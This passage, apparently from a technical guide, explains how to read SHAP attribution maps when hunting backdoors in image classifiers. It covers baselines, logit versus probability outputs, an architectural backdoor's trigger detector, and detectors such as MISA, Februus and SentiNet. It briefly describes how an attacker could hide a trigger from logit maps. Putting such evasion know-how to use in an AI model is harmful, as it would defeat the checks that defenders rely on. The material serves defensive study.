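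The person making the map also chooses which output to explain, such as a logit, a probability or the difference between two logits. With a bad choice of baseline or output, a trigger can fail to appear on the map even though the backdoor works.

### What can stand in for a missing pixel

A baseline is supposed to represent missing information, but no pixel value simply means "missing". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares this to a medical model that uses blood sugar, where a level of zero would indicate a fatal condition rather than missing data. Black is likewise a meaningful value in photographs. With a black baseline, the paper's map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale.

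Black has a natural meaning in some datasets. In pictures of handwritten digits it means "no ink", and Gu and colleagues put their bright-pixel triggers in a corner that is black in every clean image. A black baseline is also easy to reproduce. Mid-grey, or the average colour of the training set, is a better guess at a typical pixel in a photograph, and both black and white patterns stand out against it, though a grey trigger would not.

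The colour of an all-zero baseline depends on how the software encodes pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps for the two networks, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was a black image for both.

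A blurred baseline keeps the image's colours and rough layout but removes its detail. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that it gives more credit to fine detail, since blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. If the trigger is a small checkerboard, blurring turns it grey, so all its cells can get credit. In a large plain square, only the pixels near the edges can get credit, because the middle keeps its colour. Blurring barely changes the effect of a sepia filter, so the blurred baseline may already produce the target class.

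Inpainting fills each gap from the surrounding pixels, so the composite images look more like photographs. The SHAP software offers both blurring and inpainting. Because the fill depends on which pixels are present, inpainting comes closer than a fixed baseline to Lundberg and Lee's general definition of a missing feature. But inpainting can also repair a trigger. If half of a yellow square is missing, inpainting may repaint that half from the other, so the backdoor keeps working until the whole square is gone.

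With dataset baselines, the software averages over many real images, so the result doesn't depend on one chosen colour. Many of the composites are odd, such as a dog with patches of a truck. The baseline images also have to be clean. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images for their traffic-sign networks. If the baseline images came from such a training set, about a tenth would contain the trigger, and a fixed trigger would lose about a tenth of its attribution.

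Choosing background images from a particular class can also help. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), on pathology slides, warns that a dataset mean tends to favour the dominant class and that random samples may belong to the same class as the input. To explain tumour slides, it uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. The equivalent for a dog photograph labelled "frog" would be a background of clean dog photographs.

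The closest possible baseline for an image containing a trigger is the same photograph without it. Every pixel outside the trigger then matches its baseline and gets zero, while the trigger gets the entire change in the output. The map would look perfect for any network, so it is not evidence that the method located the trigger. The same is true of a baseline made by inpainting only the suspicious patch. Such maps are useful for dividing the change in output among the parts of the patch.

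### A pixel that matches its baseline gets zero

If $x_i=b_i$, switching pixel $i$ from its baseline value to its image value changes nothing, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, and the pixel's Shapley value is exactly zero by the null-player axiom. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP also give zero, because both multiply by $x_i-b_i$. Taking more samples doesn't change this, and the additivity check still passes.

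In colour images this applies to each channel separately. Pure yellow has full red and green but no blue, so against a black baseline its blue channel gets zero attribution, even though the lack of blue is all that distinguishes yellow from white.

The nine-pixel checkerboard trigger adds 9 to the frog logit only when it is complete. Suppose its corners and centre are white and its other four cells are black. If the baseline differs from the trigger at every cell, each cell gets a SHAP value of 1. With a black baseline, the four black cells are present in every composite, so the trigger is complete once the five white cells are added. Each white cell then gets $9/5=1.8$ and each black cell gets 0, even though painting one black cell white in the triggered image would lower the frog logit by 9.

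Copying the red pixels from this map onto another photograph adds only five white dots, which don't activate the backdoor unless the photograph is already black in the gaps between them. MISA, a detector by Kiourti and colleagues, relies on this kind of cut-and-paste step.

A black baseline works even worse when the trigger is an all-black square, because the baseline then contains the trigger too. Suppose the backdoor adds 9 to the frog logit whenever the nine pixels in one corner are black, and the dog always lowers that logit by 2. If a grey image has a frog logit of 0.5, the dog photograph with the trigger has 7.5 and the black baseline has 9.5. SHAP attributes the difference of −2 entirely to the dog. The map for "frog" therefore shows a blue dog and no red, even though the backdoor caused the model to classify the image as a frog.

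Some networks may instead respond to the edge between the black square and its lighter surroundings. A plain black image then doesn't activate the backdoor, but the square still gets zero attribution. All the credit goes to the lighter pixels next to it, so the map shows a red frame around a blank square.

Adding a second baseline exposes these failures because no pixel can match both black and white, so every pixel can receive attribution in at least one of the two maps. The table gives the attributions for both triggers, assuming that only the exact colours activate the backdoor.

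| Baseline | Checkerboard: each white cell | Checkerboard: each black cell | Black square: each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of black and white | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

It is better to view the maps from the black and white baselines separately than to average them, because a disagreement between them may indicate a trigger, although a black dog would produce a similar one. Superpixels fix only the checkerboard case. A region that contains the whole checkerboard gets 9 against any of the three colours, but a region that contains only the black square still gets zero against black.

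The other simple check is to classify the baseline itself. If the network labels a black image "frog" but gives grey and white images other labels, black areas deserve a closer look. This is only a lead, since every classifier has to give a black image some label.

Sturmfels and colleagues also describe a baseline that replaces every pixel with the valid value farthest from it, so no pixel can match its baseline. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it is a poor representation of "missing".

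### Evidence on baseline choice

For ordinary images, the choice of constant baseline colour may matter little on average. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of integrated gradients with twelve baselines. On the vision transformer EVA-02, all five constant baselines, including black and white, scored between 0.537 and 0.538 on a deletion test, where lower is better. A baseline that rearranged parts of the image scored 0.659. The effects of the other baselines varied by network, and no baseline was consistently best.

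Those averages give little information about a trigger that matches the baseline. A deletion test also has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can change which attribution method scores best.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons that were less favourable to zeros. In one, the mean image and the mean colour gave better results, while zeros gave poor and unreliable ones. Another study used a baseline on the classifier's decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely. For backdoors, Yang and colleagues found that recalibrating the attributions with more suitable references consistently improved path-integration methods on three image datasets.

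In the IARPA final report, Reese and colleagues similarly write that attribution results are "highly dependent on the choice of baseline", especially with integrated gradients, and that a zero vector and a mean input can lead to different attributions. They suggest research on adaptive baselines but don't recommend a particular one.

Published backdoor studies have used different baselines. Kiourti and colleagues used a black image as the DeepSHAP baseline for two sets of small greyscale images and for CIFAR-10, and a set of evaluation images for traffic signs. A black baseline is easy to defend for the greyscale digits, but with CIFAR-10's colour photographs, any black part of a trigger gets no credit at the input.

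*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove the dependence on the baseline. Its method adds noise and a second copy of the baseline to the images along the path of integrated gradients. The formula still multiplies the result by $x_i-b_i$, so a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero against a black baseline, even though the paper says the method guarantees baseline independence. The paper's visual comparison could not reveal this problem because it used five baselines of random noise on a photograph of a car, and random noise rarely matches a pixel exactly.

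### Logit or probability

The softmax function compresses large differences in logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the frog logit starts 4 below the dog logit. Patch A raises the frog logit by 12 and patch B raises it by 6, so their SHAP values for the logit are 12 and 6. Together, the patches raise the frog probability from 1.8% to almost 100%, and their SHAP values for the probability are 55 and 43 percentage points. Patch B alone raises the probability to 88%, which leaves little for A to add when B is added first.

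The probability is the better choice for explaining the model's reported confidence, and the logit for showing how much each patch raises or lowers the class score. Yang and colleagues found that explaining logits located triggers better than explaining probabilities, with both gradient and path-integration methods. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. They did not test SHAP or DeepLIFT, so their results are only indirect evidence about SHAP maps.

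Some of the attribution methods that Reese and colleagues describe explain the loss instead. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$, a positive contribution makes class $c$ less likely, so software that colours positive values red will show the evidence for the class in blue.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Logits have a more serious problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out for gradients. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probabilities stay the same for every image:

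$$\frac{e^{z_c+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k}}=p_c$$

The logit attributions do change. Because Shapley values are linear,

$$\phi_i(z_c+g)=\phi_i(z_c)+\phi_i(g)$$

and so the map for every class gains the map of $g$, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

An attacker could use this to hide a trigger. Suppose the trigger adds 9 to the frog logit and leaves the other logits alone. If the attacker then changes the network to subtract 9 from every logit whenever the trigger is present, the backdoor works exactly as before.

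| Output explained | Trigger's SHAP value before | Trigger's SHAP value after |
|---|---|---|
| Frog logit | +9 | 0 |
| Dog logit | 0 | −9 |
| Frog logit minus dog logit | +9 | +9 |

The trigger has disappeared from the frog-logit map and now appears in blue on the map for every other class. The two networks assign the same probabilities to every image, so it makes no sense to ask whether the trigger "really" raises the frog logit or lowers all the others.

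Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They altered the network without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps based on logits then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same. The problem may also arise without an attacker. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

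Logit maps of normally trained networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this is because a logit's gradient partly reflects what images of the class look like. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 to strengthen this relationship, and its gradient maps improved while its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A clear logit map may therefore show what makes an image look like a frog, which can differ from what makes the network choose "frog" over "dog".

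### Comparing two classes

The difference between two logits avoids the problem because $g$ cancels. It also depends only on the probabilities:

$$z_{\text{frog}}-z_{\text{dog}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{frog}}}{p_{\text{dog}}}$$

A logit has no upper limit, unlike a probability, so it doesn't level off when the trigger is strong. For a triggered dog photograph, the natural choice is the target class's logit minus the original class's logit, because explaining this difference shows why the network prefers "frog" to "dog". In deployment, the original class may be unknown. Kiourti and colleagues explain the predicted class, which is always available. Its logit can be compared with that of the class the picture appears to show, or with the second-highest logit.

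A difference between two classes shows only what separates them, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. With many classes, an alternative is $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, which compares the target with all the other classes together and is also unaffected by $g$. Yang and colleagues also tested a contrastive output, which compares a class with its rivals. It worked about as well as the better of logits and probabilities for path-integration methods, but worse for plain gradient methods.

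Shapley values are linear in the output they explain, so subtracting the dog-logit map from the frog-logit map gives the difference map, provided that both use the same baseline. With a sampling method, both should also use the same coalitions, so that they don't add separate random errors.

### Checklist

1. Describe the baseline as a colour or a set of images, never just as "zero".
2. Classify every baseline. If the result is the suspected target class, use another baseline as well.
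3. Make separate maps against black and white, and look for areas that appear in only one of them.
4. Take background images from a trusted clean source, not from the suspect model's training set.
5. Don't rely on a blurred baseline if the trigger could be a colour filter or a large plain patch.
6. Explain the target logit minus the original-class logit. If a map shows a single logit, make the maps for the other classes too.
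7. Publish the baseline, the output and the classes together with the map.

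## Reading red and blue maps of clean and triggered images

SHAP's image plot shows the explained image on the left and, to its right, one panel for each explained class. In each panel, red pixels raised the score of that class relative to the baseline, and blue pixels lowered it. Blue on a dog's face in the "frog" panel means that the face lowered the "frog" score. Values near zero are transparent, so a faint grey copy of the image shows through.

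### How the plot turns values into colours

Snyk, a security company, hosts an older copy of the plotting code. The code first adds up the SHAP values of each pixel's three colour channels, so a pixel with +3 in its red channel and −3 in its blue channel looks blank. It then applies one colour scale, symmetric around zero, to every panel and every image in the figure. The scale ends at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values, and all pixels beyond that point get the deepest red or blue.

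This cut-off can make a small trigger look no stronger than its surroundings. The ten panels for a CIFAR-10 image contain 10,240 values, about ten of which are above the 99.9th percentile. Suppose nine trigger pixels each have a SHAP value of 1 in the "frog" panel, and no other value in the figure exceeds 0.1. The scale ends at 0.1 or lower, so an ordinary pixel with a value of 0.1 looks as red as a trigger pixel with ten times the effect. Printing the largest values next to the plot shows the difference.

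Separate figures usually have different scales. In *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*, on GitHub, a SHAP user proposed a fixed scale. The user wanted to follow one image through a network's training, but the scale changed with every plot, which made the sequence meaningless. Plotting a clean image and a triggered one in the same figure is the best way to compare them.

SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition* plots only the four most probable classes for each image. For a clean image, these will often not include the backdoor's target class, so the user has to request that class's panel by name.

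### A clean handwritten digit

SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* explains a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Each image has ten panels, one for each digit. The baseline is 100 randomly chosen training images. The network ends in a softmax layer, so the SHAP values are changes in probability.

Some of the most important pixels in these maps are blank. According to SHAP's package description, the blank middle matters for a "0", and the gap at the top of a "4" makes it a four instead of a nine. A blank pixel can have a SHAP value because some of the background images have ink there. Suppose 40 of the 100 background images have ink across the gap, and that ink there always raises the probability of "9" by 20 percentage points. The blank gap contributes −20 points compared with each of those 40 images and nothing compared with the other 60. The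 average is −8 points, so the gap is blue in the "9" panel. With an all-black baseline, the gap's value would be zero because the baseline has no ink there either.

Intel's *Explaining Custom CNN MNIST Classification Using the Attributions Explainer* shows the opposite case, fours that a network misread as nines. Some of these fours have closed tops, which appear red in the "9" panel.

### Why an unlikely class can have the most vivid panel

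By additivity, the values in a panel sum to the probability of its class minus the average probability of that class over the baseline images. With a balanced set of digits as the baseline, that average is roughly 10% for each class. If the network is almost certain that an image is a "2", the values in the "2" panel total about +90 percentage points, and those in each of the other panels total about −10. A total of −10 can be the sum of +40 and −50, so the panel for a class with almost no probability can still show large areas of strong red and blue.

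In *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, the most prominent colours for one image of a "2" were in the "7" panel, although the network gave "7" a far lower probability than "2". The SHAP values for this image were also about ten times as large as those for another "2" that the same network classified correctly.

A pixel's exact SHAP values sum to zero across the ten panels if the maps explain probabilities, but not necessarily if they explain logits. This follows by linearity, because the ten probabilities sum to one for the image, for the baseline and for every mixture of the two. In probability maps, a trigger pixel that is red for "frog" must therefore be blue for at least one other class.

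The map for a class can look sensible even when the network chose a different class. The same article gives an example from a weaker network, with 87% accuracy, that misread a "0" as a "5". The probabilities of the two classes differed by about one percentage point and added up to 54%. The "0" panel marked the blank middle, as it does for correctly classified zeros, while the "5" panel had only a few red pixels.

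### A backdoor built into the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues illustrate their architectural backdoor with AlexNet, a convolutional network. In the ordinary version, a pooling layer averages the output of the convolutional layers down to a 6-by-6 grid and passes it to the fully connected layers. The backdoored version adds a connection from the original image to the pooling layer, where a fixed formula detects the trigger. The detector needs the original image because convolutional layers with unknown weights would transform the trigger unpredictably. The detector has no trainable weights, so retraining can't overwrite it.

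Their first detector responded to a 3-by-3 block of white pixels, which also occurs in ordinary photographs. The improved one responds to black and white pixels close together. For pixel values $x$ from −1 (black) to 1 (white), it computes

$$A=\text{avgpool}\bigl[(e^{\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\bigr]\cdot\text{avgpool}\bigl[(e^{-\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\bigr]$$

where avgpool takes the average over each 3-by-3 window. The constants for the first detector were $\beta=1$, $\delta=1$ and $\alpha=10$. With these, the term inside the first average is about 224 for a white pixel, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.01 for a black one. In the second average, black and white swap places. The product is therefore large only if the window contains both colours.

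| 3-by-3 window | $A$ |
|---|---|
| All mid-grey | 0 |
| All white or all black | 2.3 |
| One white pixel among eight black ones | 5,000 |
| Straight edge, with six white pixels and three black | 11,200 |
| Checkerboard | 12,400 |

After another pooling step, the network adds $A$ to its ordinary activations. This changes little for most photographs, but the checkerboard makes $A$ large enough to outweigh the other activations. A hard edge between pure black and pure white would have nearly the same effect. The backdoor barely reduced accuracy on clean images, so such edges are probably uncommon in CIFAR-10. The attacker needs them to be uncommon, because if the detector responded often during training, the training could adjust the other weights to subtract its effect.

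The researchers tested this backdoor on CIFAR-10 in VGG-11, another convolutional network, alongside a control and two other attacks. One attack was the data poisoning of Gu and colleagues, and in the other the attacker edited a trained network's weights by hand.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
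| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The attacker does not choose a target class for the architectural backdoor. Its signal reaches all ten classes in the same way, so the label for triggered images depends on the weights the network learned. That label sometimes changed during fine-tuning. After the researchers retrained a network on the faces of 12 celebrities, it labelled all their triggered examples "Will Smith" with 100% confidence.

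In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a variant that connects the detector to a single output. This variant sent every triggered image to the chosen class, but its unusual output layer makes it easier to spot by inspecting the architecture. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the detector to arbitrary triggers.

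### The dog and frog maps

An appendix to the 2022 paper contains 16 SHAP maps covering all four models. Each model has maps for the correct class, "dog", and for the backdoored class, "frog", with and without a checkerboard in the bottom left corner.

The appendix gives no SHAP values and doesn't discuss what the maps show. It doesn't name the explainer, the baseline or the model output being explained, which could be a logit or a probability. It describes SHAP as "exploring the gradients inside the model", so the explainer was probably DeepSHAP or expected gradients. The conference version has the same text and caption. The figure is best treated as an illustration, because readers already know where the trigger is.

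Additivity does lead one to expect certain totals. A model's clean and triggered maps should use the same baseline, whose output cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

$$\sum_i\phi_i(x')-\sum_i\phi_i(x)=f(x')-f(x)$$

Suppose the checkerboard moves a backdoored model from 95% "dog" and 1% "frog" to 1% "dog" and 97% "frog". The total of its dog map should then fall by 94 percentage points, and the total of its frog map should rise by 96. The control model's totals should change much less on most photographs, since the checkerboard lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points. Checking these predictions would require the numerical values behind the maps.

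The equation does not determine where in the image the change appears. Most of it will probably be on the checkerboard, but other pixels that are identical in both images can also change colour in the maps. In the earlier three-player example, the dog's SHAP value for "frog" is −2 in the clean photograph and −1 in the triggered one. The frog total rises by 10, of which the trigger accounts for 9 and the dog for 1.

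For the architectural backdoor, the detector's formula also suggests how SHAP would divide the trigger's share among its pixels. If the trigger is a checkerboard with five white cells and four black ones, the baseline is mid-grey, and the frog output rises in proportion to $A$, then every pair of one white and one black cell adds the same amount. There are 20 such pairs, and the two cells in each pair split its contribution equally. Each white cell belongs to four pairs and gets 10% of the total, while each black cell belongs to five and gets 12.5%. All nine cells should therefore be red, with the black ones slightly more intense.

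If the maps explain logits, the dog map of the architectural model is harder to predict. Because the detector's signal reaches every class, the dog logit could rise from 6 to 40 while the frog logit rises from 2 to 90. The checkerboard would then be red on both maps, even though the network now predicts "frog". If the maps explain probabilities instead, the checkerboard would probably be blue on the dog map.

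A map of a single image can also be noisy. Therefore, *AntidoteRT* (2022), a defence against poisoned training data, combines the heatmaps of images that a network misclassified in the same way and subtracts a combined heatmap of correctly classified images. It uses GradCAM++, a different attribution method, but the same subtraction works with SHAP maps.

### Why a clean image's map does not show the backdoor

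A clean photograph should produce the same map whether or not the network has a backdoor. The network's output is $f=g+h$, where $g$ is the output without the backdoor and $h$ is the change the backdoor makes. For the architectural backdoor, $g$ is the output of the same network with the detector disconnected. Since Shapley values are linear, the map of $f$ is the sum of the maps of $g$ and $h$.

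Every coalition is a mixture of the photograph and the baseline. If neither contains the trigger, and no mixture of them forms it, then $h$ is zero for every coalition. Every pixel is therefore a null player in $h$, so $\phi_i(h)=0$ and $f$ and $g$ have the same map. This holds for both the "frog" and "dog" panels, and taking more samples won't reveal a difference.

The gradient-based explainers have the same limitation, because blends of the photograph and the baseline don't normally contain the trigger either.

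A mixture of photograph and baseline pixels can form the trigger by accident, but this usually has little effect. Suppose the photograph's bottom left corner is white, the baseline is black, and the backdoor adds 9 to the frog logit only for an exact 3×3 checkerboard there with white corners and a white centre. The trigger appears when the five white pixels come from the photograph and the four black ones come from the baseline. In a random joining order, each of the five has a 1 in 630 chance of completing the checkerboard, and each of the four has a 1 in 504 chance of destroying a complete one. Their SHAP values are therefore about +0.014 and −0.018 respectively. In theory, this gives the clean map a faint red and blue checkerboard, but values this small, at most 0.2% of the backdoor's effect, would disappear in the sampling error.

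The architectural detector is less strict, so accidental activations are more common. One white pixel among eight black ones produces 40% of the checkerboard's signal. Mixing a black baseline with any photograph that has pure white pixels could activate the detector, so some of the colour in a clean map could come from the backdoor. That colour would lie around the white parts of the photograph, its red and blue would cancel in total, and it would not reveal a checkerboard in the corner. A mid-grey baseline largely avoids the problem.

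*Rethinking interpretation* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about maps of individual images in general: someone who doesn't know whether an image contains a trigger can't use them to identify a backdoor. *NeuronInspect* (2019) agrees that revealing a trigger with a heatmap of a clean image is difficult, but tries to do so with a modified gradient map. A gradient also reflects how the model's output would respond to small changes towards an absent trigger, so it can contain traces of a backdoor that a SHAP map leaves out. Some searches that need no triggered image rely on this.

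Some backdoors could change the output without leaving any sign in a map. Servers often process several users' inputs together in a batch, and the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an architectural backdoor can manipulate the outputs of other users in the same batch. The trigger may then be in another user's image, so a map of the affected image would have no trigger pixels to highlight.

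### Common misreadings

- "Red means that brightening the pixel would raise the score." This is how to read a plain gradient map, as *Saliency Maps* explains. In a SHAP map, a black pixel can be red because its blackness helped, and brightening it may then lower the score.
- "Blue on the dog in the frog panel is a sign of tampering." A network without a backdoor should also treat a dog as evidence against "frog".
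- "Red on the checkerboard proves that there is a backdoor." The checkerboard also lowered the control's accuracy, so an ordinary network responds to it to some extent. If nothing else in the figure has a large value, the colour scale can turn a small response into deep red. The size of the change in the output is a better guide than the colour.
- "A blank area has no influence." Its pixels may match the baseline, or positive and negative contributions may cancel across colour channels or background images.
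- "A triggered image always has a red patch." A whole-image trigger that adds 9 to a logit contributes less than 0.01 per pixel if the credit is spread evenly over 1,024 pixels. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that nothing prevents an architectural backdoor from using such a trigger.

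## Testing whether the highlighted pixels cause the prediction

Red pixels on a "frog" map suggest that those pixels made the network predict "frog". Anyone who can run the network can check this with edited images. In the replacement test, they fill the red pixels with something neutral and see whether the label goes back to "dog". In the pasting test, they copy the red pixels into other photographs and see whether the network labels those "frog" too.

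Let the mask $M$ be 1 for the pixels that the map picks out and 0 elsewhere. With $x$ for the suspicious image, $r$ for the replacement pixels and $c$ for a clean image, the edited images are

$$x^{\text{replaced}}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot r,\qquad c^{\text{pasted}}=(1-M)\cdot c+M\cdot x$$

Pasting the highlighted pixels into other images works the same way as stamping a trigger in an attack, except that the SHAP map determines which pixels are pasted. The test measures the conversion rate, which is the share of edited images that the classifier gives the suspicious image's label. If the mask covers exactly the trigger, the conversion rate estimates the attack success rate.

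The tests can disagree when the mask covers only part of the trigger, for example when the map marks five of the nine cells of a checkerboard.

| The backdoor needs | Replacing the five marked cells | Pasting the five marked cells |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cells | The backdoor stops working | Other images keep their labels |
| Any three cells | Four cells remain, so it still works | Other images become "frog" |

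A negative result on one test doesn't rule out that the highlighted pixels cause the prediction. Recording the logits also helps, because an edit can halve a trigger's effect without changing the predicted label.

### Replacing the highlighted pixels

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) turns the replacement test into a defence that cleans every image before the network classifies it. It uses Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from a late convolutional layer, to find the region that most supports the predicted class. It then paints a neutral colour over that region, and a generative network fills it in to match the rest of the image.

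On CIFAR-10, with an 8-by-8 picture of a flower as the trigger, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25%. The network classified 90.1% of the cleaned images correctly, about the same as a network without a backdoor on clean images. On two traffic-sign datasets and one face dataset, the attack success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.12%.

Filling the hole matters because the painted box also hides part of the real object. Without this step, accuracy fell by as much as 10%. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) gives an example in which an adversarial patch, optimised by an attacker to fool an ordinary network, made the network label a drumstick "toaster". Covering the patch changed the label to "monitor", and it changed to "drumstick" only after a generative model had filled the hole. Even a change to another wrong class, such as "monitor", is evidence that the covered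 pixels supported the target class.

For Februus, Doan and colleagues removed the largest region they could while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out images. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reimplemented Februus with simpler inpainting and found that the results depended heavily on the mask threshold and on the layer used to compute the heatmap. Smaller masks usually preserved more accuracy on clean images but let more attacks succeed.

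The test fails to reveal a backdoor if the mask misses the trigger. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, put a black square the size of the trigger over the peak of each heatmap. On ViT-Base, a vision transformer, this cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the rate rose from 34.8% to 37.2% because the most highlighted region did not include the trigger. The researchers attribute the difference to the architecture, but they also used different heatmap methods for the two kinds of network. Februus has also found triggers in convolutional networks.

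Replacement also changes the predicted labels of many clean images. The black square lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 73.9% to 63.5%. If it covers a dog's head, the network may no longer classify the image as a dog, even though the head isn't a trigger. The replacement test can show that the pixels mattered for this image, but it can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary object.

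### Pasting them into other images

Most triggers work in almost any picture, while parts of ordinary objects usually don't. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a detector based on this difference. It takes the Grad-CAM region for the predicted class, subtracts areas that also support other likely classes, and overlays what is left on 100 clean images.

A large region can change a label just by covering the object underneath. As a control, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise and records the network's average confidence. A real trigger should change the labels of many images, while the noise-filled version should leave the network confident. On a face-recognition network with a backdoor, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 clean images. On a traffic-sign network, it caught 85% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean images. Chou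 and colleagues think coarser heatmaps caused the weaker result, because the masks included parts of the picture unrelated to the trigger.

Small objects cause another kind of false alarm, because copying one into a different image can change the predicted label to that of the object. In an example from Chen and colleagues, copying a Chihuahua into a photograph of a bird made the network classify the photograph as "Chihuahua". Jujutsu therefore also runs the replacement test. It fills in the suspicious region of the original image and withdraws the alarm if the label stays the same, as it may when enough of the dog is visible outside the region. On ImageNet, this reduced false alarms from about 4% of clean images to 1.7%, and Jujutsu still detected 97% of the attacks.

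Jujutsu pastes the highlighted region over the least important part of the new image, to avoid covering the main object. This suits adversarial patches, which attackers train to work anywhere. But a backdoor may respond to its trigger only in the corner where it appeared during training, so a backdoor test should first paste the pixels in their original position.

The result also depends on which clean images are used. Doan and colleagues planted a trigger in a face-recognition network that was meant to work on only 50 of 170 people. It worked on 98% of pictures of those 50 and up to 18% of pictures of everyone else. If each person has equally many pictures, even a perfect copy of this trigger would convert at most about 41% of randomly chosen pictures, so a detector that requires 50% would miss it. Reporting a separate conversion rate for each class would show that the trigger works mainly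 on those 50 people.

### MISA, step by step

MISA, a detector published by Kiourti and colleagues in 2021, combines a SHAP map with the pasting test to check each image when the network classifies it. The defender needs the network's weights and some clean images, but no example of the trigger.

1. Compute a DeepSHAP map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Give the map to a one-class SVM, an algorithm that learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. The examples are the maps of 8,000 to 10,104 clean images. If the new map is inside the boundary, skip to step 6.
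3. Make a mask from the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean, $\phi_i>\mu+2\sigma$.
4. Copy the masked pixels into 100 random clean images from other classes.
5. Raise an alarm if at least 50% of them change to the predicted class.
6. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on the outputs of a layer inside the network, then the next layer, and so on.

The rule in step 3 works well for a small patch. Suppose the nine pixels of a checkerboard trigger each have an attribution of 1 and the other 1,015 pixels have 0. The mean is 0.009 and the standard deviation is 0.093, so the threshold is 0.195 and the mask contains exactly the nine trigger pixels. But by Cantelli's inequality, no map can have more than a fifth of its values above the rule's threshold, so the mask can never cover most of an image.

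A sample of 100 images is large enough for step 5. A patch with a true conversion rate of 30% would convert at least 50 of the 100 images only about once in 45,000 trials. So when MISA flags a clean image, it must usually be because the copied pixels or features do make the classifier give other images the same label.

Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA on 409 backdoored networks for four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In 376 networks the trigger was static, meaning it is always the same. The other 33 had dynamic triggers, whose pattern and position were drawn from a set each time. The researchers kept only networks with an attack success rate of about 90% or more, so the results provide little evidence about weak backdoors.

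MISA was compared with STRIP, a 2019 detector that needs no attribution map. STRIP blends the whole suspicious image with clean ones and measures how much the predictions vary. If a trigger still works after blending, the network keeps predicting the same class, so the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, is unusually low.

| Networks | STRIP: triggered images caught | STRIP: clean images flagged | MISA: triggered images caught | MISA: clean images flagged |
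|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, static | 49.8% | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0.5% |
| Clothing, static | 71.9% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, static | 87.8% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 15.0% |
| Traffic signs, static | 26.2% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 18.7% |
| Average, static | 58.9% | 1.4% | 97% | 15.5% |
| Average, dynamic | 72.8% | 1.8% | 98.7% | 13.8% |

Blending a triggered image with a clean one can make the trigger nearly disappear if the clean image is white where the trigger sits, and the network then gives the clean image's label. MISA instead copies the pixels at full strength.

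The table slightly overstates MISA's advantage over STRIP, because MISA's default threshold allows about ten times as many false alarms as STRIP's. Kiourti and colleagues also varied both thresholds, and MISA still caught more triggered images than STRIP. MISA's area under the curve was 96%, meaning that it would rank a random triggered image above a random clean one 96% of the time.

MISA is slow, taking from 93 milliseconds per image for digits to 290 for CIFAR-10. On average, it took about 91 times as long as classifying the image, compared with 1.32 times for STRIP.

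### Which step does the work

Kiourti and colleagues also ran MISA with steps missing.

| Version | Networks | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM without pasting | All four datasets | 98.8–99.9% | 70.3–71.5% |
| Full MISA | All four datasets | 91.2–99.4% | 0.5–27.1% |
| Pasting without SVM | 23 for traffic signs | 99.4% | 19.1% |
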